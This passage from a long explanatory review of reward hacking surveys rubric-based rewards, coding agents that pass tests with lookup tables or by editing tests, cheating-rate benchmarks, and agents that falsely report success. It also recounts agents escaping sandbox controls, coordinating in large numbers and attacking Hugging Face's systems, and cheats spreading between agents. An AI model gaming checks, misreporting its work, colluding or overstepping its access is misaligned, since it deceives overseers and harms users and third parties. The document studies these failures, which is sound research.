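Yang and colleagues tracked scores throughout training in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model, the score Claude gave on the harder part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. In the science training, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with reward models. Late in the science training, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

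Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each step. A trick that satisfies only "well organised" then earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion. All answers to the same question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. On average, the method only rescales the differences between answers, and training ignores that scale, so any benefit has to come from the added noise. This noise is greatest for an answer whose lead comes from a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

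Leaving out half the criteria raised the largest model's average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters. Scores still fell after their peak, and the peaks were about as high when no criteria were left out. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have worked better than continuing with criteria left out. But a developer needs a reference judge to find the peak, and the one used here cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training verifier.

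Most of these results come from one training run each, and in the one setting that Yang and colleagues repeated, the gain disappeared in the second run. With dropout, the medical model with 4 billion parameters scored 26.2% in the first run, three points better than without it, but 23.1% in the second, which was no better. The science gain for the largest model is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs, but the medical gains could be chance.

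Dropping criteria treats them all alike, whereas Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, looked at which criteria suffer during training. They sorted the criteria for chat questions into five broad qualities. As the total score rose, the score for communication style stagnated, and within it the score for conciseness fell steadily. The qualities that declined had few criteria and little weight. They then compared answers separately on each quality and gave every quality in the rubric equal weight. Late in training, the model trained this way scored 72.5 on a benchmark of difficult chat requests, compared with 69.5 for the better version of dropout and 67.4 for the ordinary sum. In medicine, where the weights were already more even, the method did about as well as dropout.

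### Repairing the rubric

It would be better to find a rubric's gaps before a model learns to exploit them in training, and that depends a lot on how people write the criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a request to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on the literal words may reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, even if the context shows that the person wants something else. The project's rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write any criteria.

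*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for gaps in a rubric. One model writes an answer that earns full marks under the current rubric but contains a serious flaw. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When a model only described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer, the figure was 71.7%. In training three small models, the *Rubric Armor* rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method takes many model calls for each rubric, and a mistake by the model that confirms flaws can end up in the rubric.

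The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. But one of the paper's examples shows that a repaired rubric can still leave gaps. The original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a check on where Paris is, but a model could still get the population or the river wrong, much as the user of the Outcome Pump could forbid explosions and still lose the mother to a fall. The criterion "Contains no false statements" would cover all of these errors, but only if the verifier knew enough to spot them. General criteria leave fewer gaps than specific ones, but they are harder to check because they depend more on the verifier's judgement.

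Other methods revise the rubric during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the system DR Tulu adds rules against new tricks as the model discovers them. *CARE* (2026) uses a language model to find answers that satisfy the letter of a criterion but violate its intent, and then to patch the criterion. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the model and updates both at every step.

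Fan and Yoon's method rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the verifier then agrees better with reference judgements on held-out cases. Combined with a stricter reward and other changes, the method beat ordinary rubric training by 6 to 20 percentage points on questions about medical research, but by only about 3 on the harder part of HealthBench. The check against reference judgements matters because Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a model change together, the criteria can drift away from what people wanted.

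### A list or one overall score

A rubric's main advantage over a single overall score is that people can find out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had a verdict on every criterion, so they could trace the fall in quality to long answers and missing penalties. A developer can also fix a rubric by adding a sentence, as with the criterion on staying relevant, whereas correcting a reward model usually means collecting more comparisons and retraining it.

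The case for judging each criterion separately and adding up the verdicts is weaker. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a verifier that read the whole list and gave one overall mark produced better medical answers than training with the sum, on both measures. The verifier could presumably give a low mark to an answer that met many criteria but missed the main point. However, nobody can see how it weighed the criteria.

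A single score can also reflect tacit criteria that the list leaves out, such as avoiding a patronising tone. Xia and colleagues found that each question's rubric covered only some of the qualities they had identified. They took a reward model's overall score, removed the part that the rubric results predicted, and used the remainder as an extra criterion. On chat questions, this worked better than using the rubric or the reward model alone, or adding their scores. But the remainder includes the reward model's biases, such as favouring longer answers, as well as whatever the rubric missed.

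These comparisons come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and from AI judges that may miss the same errors as the verifiers. A stronger model might meet more of the criteria without gaming them, because it has more knowledge, but it might also be better at producing phrases that earn undeserved credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, even a small model could meet most of the criteria when shown the rubric before answering. The original model then scored 0.75 with the reference judges, about twice the best score that training with the weak verifier achieved without showing the model the rubric.

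## Agents that pass the check without doing the task

Training with a rubric relies on a language model to read each answer, and the model can misread it. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. This looks more exact, but a set of tests covers only a few of the inputs the program will receive, and a correct result doesn't show how the program produced it.

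### Three programs that pass the same tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number once the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even number of entries. The developer supplies three tests: the list 1, 2, 3 should give 2, the list 5, 1, 4 should give 4, and the list containing only 7 should give 7. At least three kinds of program would pass:

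- A correct program sorts the list and deals properly with both odd and even lengths.
- A careless program sorts the list and takes one middle entry, which is wrong for a list of even length unless its two middle numbers are equal.
- A lookup table does no calculation. It recognises the three lists in the tests and returns the expected answers.

The lookup table is reward hacking, while the careless program has an ordinary bug. Adding a test with four different numbers would expose both, but an agent that can see the new test can add a fourth entry to its table. If it can edit the test file, it may be able to pass without a table.

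Researchers can easily confuse bugs with cheats when counting them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared the rewards from a weak set of tests with those from a stronger one and treated the gap as a sign of cheating, but many of the "hacks" were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried three ways of catching cheats on programming problems: running hidden tests, looking for edits to the test files and having a language model judge the work. The language model recognised clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little.

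### Why hard tasks teach more cheating

Reinforcement learning gives the lookup table the same reward as the correct program, so what an agent learns depends on how often it produces each. Suppose it solves a problem honestly in a fraction *h* of its attempts and passes by a shortcut in a fraction *c*. Shortcuts then make up *c*/(*h* + *c*) of the rewarded attempts. If *c* is 1%, this share is under 2% for an easy problem that the agent solves honestly 60% of the time, and 25% for a hard one that it solves honestly 3% of the time. If the problem has no honest solution, every rewarded attempt uses a shortcut.

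A more capable agent solves more problems honestly, but it also notices more shortcuts. It can work for longer too, and as with best-of-*n* sampling, the more it tries, the more likely it is to find a rare shortcut. Developers tend to give stronger agents harder problems, which brings *h* back down.

Whether an agent uses the shortcuts it finds depends a lot on its training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with the style of training. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

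Developers can penalise cheating during training only when they detect it, and the usual performance score may not reveal it. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as claiming too often that their answers were correct or changing a score field they could access. In some cases, their usual performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

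### How often agents cheat

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, had tried to make its software tasks hard to cheat on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that the newest models still tried to cheat, often successfully, by modifying tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing answer that the task used to check their work.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*. This is the length of the longest software tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*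 (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often AI models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested broke the rules in some runs, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thought that training methods had a substantial effect. It regards the rates as lower bounds because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some. Asking the agents about their own rule-breaking was not a reliable check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

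Models cheat much more often when they cannot succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of results for Anthropic's models, reports cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. With instructions not to cheat, these rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24%).

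The most recent comparison covers newer models and finds a much wider range of rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. The benchmark puts agents in 25 scenarios and records how often they exploit a weakness in the objective or the grading instead of completing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

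Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 other benchmarks for the tracker, and Nvidia's model still did badly on this one.

A company whose model had METR's highest cheating rate in June had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's benchmark in December, which is encouraging. The gap between developers also suggests that capable agents don't have to cheat often. But these figures don't show how large the improvement was, because METR, the British institute and Gray Swan used different tasks and different definitions of cheating. A very low rate on one benchmark is also not new, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 0% on Thaman's tasks. Gray Swan must have run its scenarios repeatedly to get a figure of 0.8%, because one cheat in a single pass would be 4%, but repeated runs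 don't add new kinds of situation.

Even a low rate of cheating matters for an agent that often has the opportunity. If an agent has 50 opportunities to cheat in a day and an independent 0.8% chance of taking each one, it has a 33% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, that rises to 88%. Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, writes that the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%".

### The Hugging Face incident

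The best-documented case of agents going far beyond their task to pass a check is from July 2026. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards on cybersecurity problems, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents got around these controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

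OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers had included these by mistake, because it can be hard to tell whether a security flaw is exploitable. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about getting a pass from the automatic scorer. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

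Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway, so a clearer statement of the scope might have made little difference. The agents' behaviour illustrates the distinction Barnett's critics had drawn between understanding a goal and being motivated by it.

The agents did misunderstand the check. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they believed it would also inspect how they had obtained them. Much of their later effort, which eventually led to the attack, went into trying to satisfy an inspection that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented. An agent's beliefs about how it will be graded can matter as much as the actual grading.

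Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would get information for the group, so it seems that not every agent was maximising its own score. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent that hesitated over such an experiment: "We should obey collective".

The evidence has gaps too. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

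Other developers have had smaller incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic searched its records and found a case from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. During the British institute's tests, one model tried to get into the institute's evaluation system, again while working on a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

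### Whether passing becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that training a system on a score doesn't necessarily make it want a high score, so such a desire may not explain these failures. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it shapes. Reward strengthens whatever internal computations led to it. If an agent is rewarded for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the computations that made it do so, and those may be about rubbish and not about reward.

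Turner then distinguishes two agents that might result from training on ratings of how many diamonds a plan will produce. One cares about diamonds, while the other cares about the ratings and so has a reason to look for worthless plans that the rater overestimates. People usually resemble the first agent. Someone choosing how to spend an evening picks the plan that feels best, but they do it to have fun, not to have a highly rated plan. If training can produce the first kind of agent, developers don't need a reward that would be safe to maximise. An imperfect reward could be enough if it taught the right habits.

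This is a good reason not to treat the reward function as a description of a system's goals. It leaves open what a system does learn from being trained on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure *reward-seeking*, which it defines as adjusting one's behaviour to what one believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

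The researchers therefore made the grader disagree with someone else. Python, a programming language, has two common ways to build a list, called comprehensions and for-loops. They further trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward comprehensions while users prefer for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

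grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (rate when the grader opposes them).

For example, if the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users' preference instead would have a negative gap. Reading about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

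Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents put users in conflict with developers or a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small and changed much less, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the shift toward the grader.

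The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion. That belief affected the early version much less.

Some evidence suggests that the measure works. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests from learned habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it expects the grader to reward that.

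These results are compatible with Turner's account of the mechanism, in which training strengthens whatever comes before a reward. Working out what the grader will reward can come before a reward on almost any task. The results count somewhat against Turner's more optimistic expectation that agents probably won't end up mainly optimising their reward. However, they come from one unreleased training run, and a model can be sensitive to graders without mainly optimising for their scores.

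*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why reward-seeking might grow. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 training steps. If they use one type of task, a habit useful only for that task and the general habit of working out what the grader will reward can each be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If they use 1,000 types of task, each specialised habit has only 10 chances to be rewarded, while the general one still has 10,000. In the model, a general habit that starts out very rare can still become dominant if training is diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the habit's starting probability on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor each time.

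This prediction is awkward for developers, who would normally expect varied training to teach broader skills and fewer narrow tricks. However, it comes from a simplified model. Variety would also favor a general habit of doing what the user meant if that habit earned as much reward, but it would earn less on tasks with faulty tests.

Researchers differ on how far this has gone. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like an attempt to do well in training and evaluations. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, goes further, arguing that present training methods already produce models that aim for high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano 2026, as summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

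### From one kind of task to another

Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave outside coding. They taught the model about ways to cheat and then trained it in real coding environments where these worked. Around the time it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores rose on all six measures of wider misbehaviour, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. In a comparison run that penalised cheating, those scores did not rise.

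A second Anthropic experiment, by Qi and colleagues in August 2026, gave a narrower result. They trained a version of Claude in environments they knew were easy to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then cheated and hacked its way through a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, which it had not done before this training. It still refused ordinary requests to help with terrorism and resisted attempts to persuade it to "go rogue". It gave in to such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

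The two experiments used different models and training, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The later result better fits what Højmark and colleagues measured, since the bad behaviour appeared when the model had a visible grader to satisfy. That is less alarming than a general turn towards malice but easier to miss, because a developer who tested this model only with ordinary conversations would have found very little wrong.

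### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, as if a test for the median program required the answer 5 for the list 1, 2, 3. Correct code failed the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass it, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault.

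Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

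Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission or because the cheat shows them how to pass, and the experiments support both explanations. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that having a working method also matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

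How much the habit persisted depended on the situation. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

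Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, because Vaid cites other researchers who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use. But a cheating rate measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong for the same agents in a team.

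Agents began cheating without a planted example when Google DeepMind set 100 of them to work on mathematical conjectures. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that some agents found a way to fool the grader within an hour and that the trick quickly spread through the group's message system and shared library. Other agents then used the same channels to check the fraudulent proofs, warn the others and file complaints, although nobody had told them to.

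## Handing a task to a capable system

A coding agent's work comes with tests, however incomplete, but much of the work people would like to hand over does not. Suppose the director of a city's housing department needs a report on the city's housing shortage within a week. The director gives the job to an AI agent that can search the web, read the department's records and do calculations. The agent will certainly produce a report, but the director has to explain what would make it good and then check whether it is.

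### The brief and the intention behind it

The director wants the report to help the city council choose sensibly between loosening its building rules, subsidising rents and buying land. To do that, it has to be accurate, specific to this city and clear to councillors who will spend only half an hour reading it. It should be candid about what nobody knows, and fair enough that opponents of new building will accept its figures. It must not reveal anything about individual tenants. But the director's brief is only one sentence long: "Write a report on the city's housing shortage, its causes and the main options."

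Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe a prompt like this as a "lossy projection" of what the user intends. The user has an intention *I* and communicates a prompt *P*, which the agent optimises. They compare *P* to a proxy reward and *I* to the true reward. By this comparison, an agent that follows the prompt to the letter but violates the intention is reward hacking, even though nobody is training it. The gap between *I* and *P* contains unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. Rejected alternatives are probably the easiest to overlook. If the council dropped a plan to buy a disused rail yard last year because the soil was contaminated, and nobody wrote that down, the agent may well recommend buying it.

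How much of the writer's intent is lost in a prompt also depends on what the reader already knows. A colleague who has read the department's last ten reports can infer a great deal from one sentence, and a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people with similar jobs.

However, no reader can infer a decision the director hasn't made, and "shortage" has several meanings. Suppose the city has 200,000 households and 206,000 homes. Subtraction gives a surplus of 6,000. But if 5% of homes need to be vacant at any time because they are between tenants, the city needs 200,000/0.95, or about 210,500 homes, and is short by about 4,500. If another 9,000 households would form as soon as adult children and flatmates could afford to move out, the city needs 209,000/0.95 = 220,000 homes and is short by 14,000. And if 30,000 poorer tenants pay more rent than they can afford, one could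 say the city is short of 30,000 affordable homes. Each figure is correct by its own definition. An agent left to choose could pick the figure with the most easily available data, or the one the director seems to be hoping for.

### What the director can check

The director can write a longer brief or add a checklist. Each addition rules out some bad reports but lets others through, and the cost of finding the bad ones varies widely. The table uses invented but plausible costs.

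| What the director asks for | How the agent could do it badly | What would reveal this | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on the shortage | A fluent essay that could be about any city | Reading it | Half an hour |
| One estimate of the shortage | The definition with the easiest data | Working out the estimate under other definitions | Half a day |
| A source for each of 120 figures | Real documents that don't support the figures | Reading every source | 30 hours |
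| A comparison of three options | One serious option beside two feeble ones | A specialist's opinion | Several days |
| The option that will help most | A forecast with convenient assumptions | Waiting to see what happens | Years |

Sampling makes some of this checking faster. Suppose six of the 120 figures are false and it takes 15 minutes to compare a figure with its source. In three hours the director can check 12 figures chosen at random, with a 52% chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking 40 figures takes ten hours and lowers that chance to 8%. It would be better to start with the figures that would change the recommendation if they were wrong, but the director would have to understand the argument well enough to pick them out, and neither method would reveal what the report omits.

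The agent's own account of its work is the easiest check, but a poor one. *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, published by Zapier, which sells automation software, describes tests in which models had to complete a whole workflow across several apps. When they failed, they usually reported success anyway. Claude Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University was more like commissioning a report. According to Inc. Russia, researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each, and the systems produced 135 papers. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done. In 21 cases, the system had narrowed the task without saying so. A system asked for a report on a city's housing could do the same by covering only the districts with good data and still presenting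 the result as a report on the city. The figure of 114 is rough, because the judge was GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

### Why a bonus can make the work worse

The director could hire a consultant instead, a kind of relationship economists have studied for decades. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measured work can be worse than none. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured results. Because time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a larger bonus increases total effort but also moves effort away from whatever the employer can't measure.

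Suppose a consultant will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and divide the time however the client likes. The job needs two kinds of work, statistics and a mix of interviews and thought, but the client can count only the statistics. Let the report's value be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each kind. With 20 hours on each, the value is √(20 × 20) = 20. If the client adds a bonus for every table of statistics, the consultant works 50 hours, all on tables, and the value falls to √(50 × 0) = 0. Because the consultant has no preference between the two kinds of work, even a tiny bonus would shift all the effort to tables, so the best bonus is zero.

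This result depends on the worker doing a reasonable job without a bonus and on the unmeasured part of the work being essential. If the consultant disliked all work, or if compiling tables made the interviews better, some bonus would be worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and then pay a bonus for the first without damaging the second.

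An AI agent doesn't tire or prefer leisure to work, so it lacks the cost of effort on which the model relies. But the parts of a report still compete for pages, computing budget and the councillors' half hour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires only a shared budget of this kind, not a cost of effort.

For an agent, the nearest thing to a bonus is the reward in training, or a program that generates many drafts and keeps the one that scores best on the checklist. "Weak incentives" then means optimising less against the measured criteria. How well that works depends on how good the model's work is without that optimisation, and in some cases the work is better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, every rubric reward made medical answers less appropriate, while training on good examples made them more appropriate.

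The advice on job design carries over best, and following it costs less than it does with people. The director can have one agent compile the statistics under strict checks and a second interpret them without a checklist, and doesn't have to hire another consultant.

### Gaps that shared norms fill

In their 2018 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward to a contract. Contracts always have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more clauses takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of the things the parties care about. Reward designers leave gaps for much the same reasons.

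People manage with incomplete contracts because much of what holds an agreement together is unwritten. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract pays only for speed and doesn't mention vases. Any court or colleague would assume the job didn't include breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes doesn't have this shared understanding, so it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that developers would need to build systems that could fill such gaps by consulting shared norms, as people do.

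Language models have since learned most of these norms from human writing, but agents don't reliably apply them. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a benchmark called ShellBench, where agents handle personal tasks in an environment containing emails, calendars and receipts. About 10% of the attempts with a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents failed in 79.5% of cases to allow for a child who needed collecting from school, though few human assistants would need to be told to do this.

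Contracts can also be enforced. A consultant who pads a report risks getting a bad reference, losing the next commission and perhaps being sued. A company that sells an AI agent can lose customers too, but the agent itself faces nothing comparable. If somebody notices the padding and reports it, the developer may train the next version differently.

Norms also reflect human limits. A consultant might phone a dozen landlords to ask how many of their flats are empty, but an agent could email every landlord in the city within the hour. There is no settled custom about whether that is acceptable, because no consultant could have done it.

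### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) considers what might happen if a whole society, rather than one director, delegated its work in this way. Its main example is an election. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, a company could test thousands of report styles to learn which ones councillors approve, but it can't run the city for twenty years with each report to learn which leads to better housing.

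Institutions already find measurable goals easier to pursue than ones that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through so many strategies. Proxies would work for a while and then stop tracking what people cared about. A police force judged on complaints and on how safe people feel could end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. At first people would notice such problems and fix the measures. As the economy became more complicated, the fixes would become too difficult for unaided human reasoning, so people would delegate the fixes too, again with a measurable goal. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

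This part of the argument doesn't imply that machines will kill people. Christiano wrote in the comments that developers could probably avoid such obvious failures even while specifying goals badly, and that they would most likely solve the problem well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

One critic replied with the story of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the 1940s. The algorithm efficiently finds the best solution to a large class of problems, and Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and adopted a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people always apply a new method too widely at first, then notice the absurd results and stop before much harm is done. The critic added that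 nobody has stopped valuing love or justice just because computers can't put a number on them. The critic also asked why trouble with hard-to-measure things should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses, such as problems with little data and working out causes, since one could tell a similar story of decline about each.

Defenders of the argument pointed out that the algorithm only gave Dantzig a recommendation, which he could ignore. A system that acts on its own may do something before anyone checks, and its mistakes can be much subtler than 500 gallons of vinegar. In Christiano's scenario, AI also runs most of the economy, which has no real historical precedent. One defender expected other weaknesses to fade as the technology improved, but thought that getting systems to do what people mean was the problem most likely to remain hard.

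The two sides also disagreed about whether the decline had already begun. Stuart Russell said social media algorithms that maximise clicks were pushing people towards extreme and more predictable views. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the company had changed its approach some time before.

Commenters on Christiano's essay raised other objections. Carl Shulman thought a slow decline would be unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose control almost completely. Donald Hobson argued that failures would be frequent and visible enough to learn from. For example, a system told to reduce crime might lengthen the form for reporting it, and people would quickly realise what it was doing. Hobson thought the system would need many such corrections before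 it found a method that people didn't notice. This is partly reassuring, but a series of corrections could also select for methods that escape notice.

Dantzig's diet is good evidence about failures that anyone can recognise, but much weaker evidence about failures that are harder to notice, such as a report that passes inspection because it uses a convenient definition of a shortage.

### Two models with the same score

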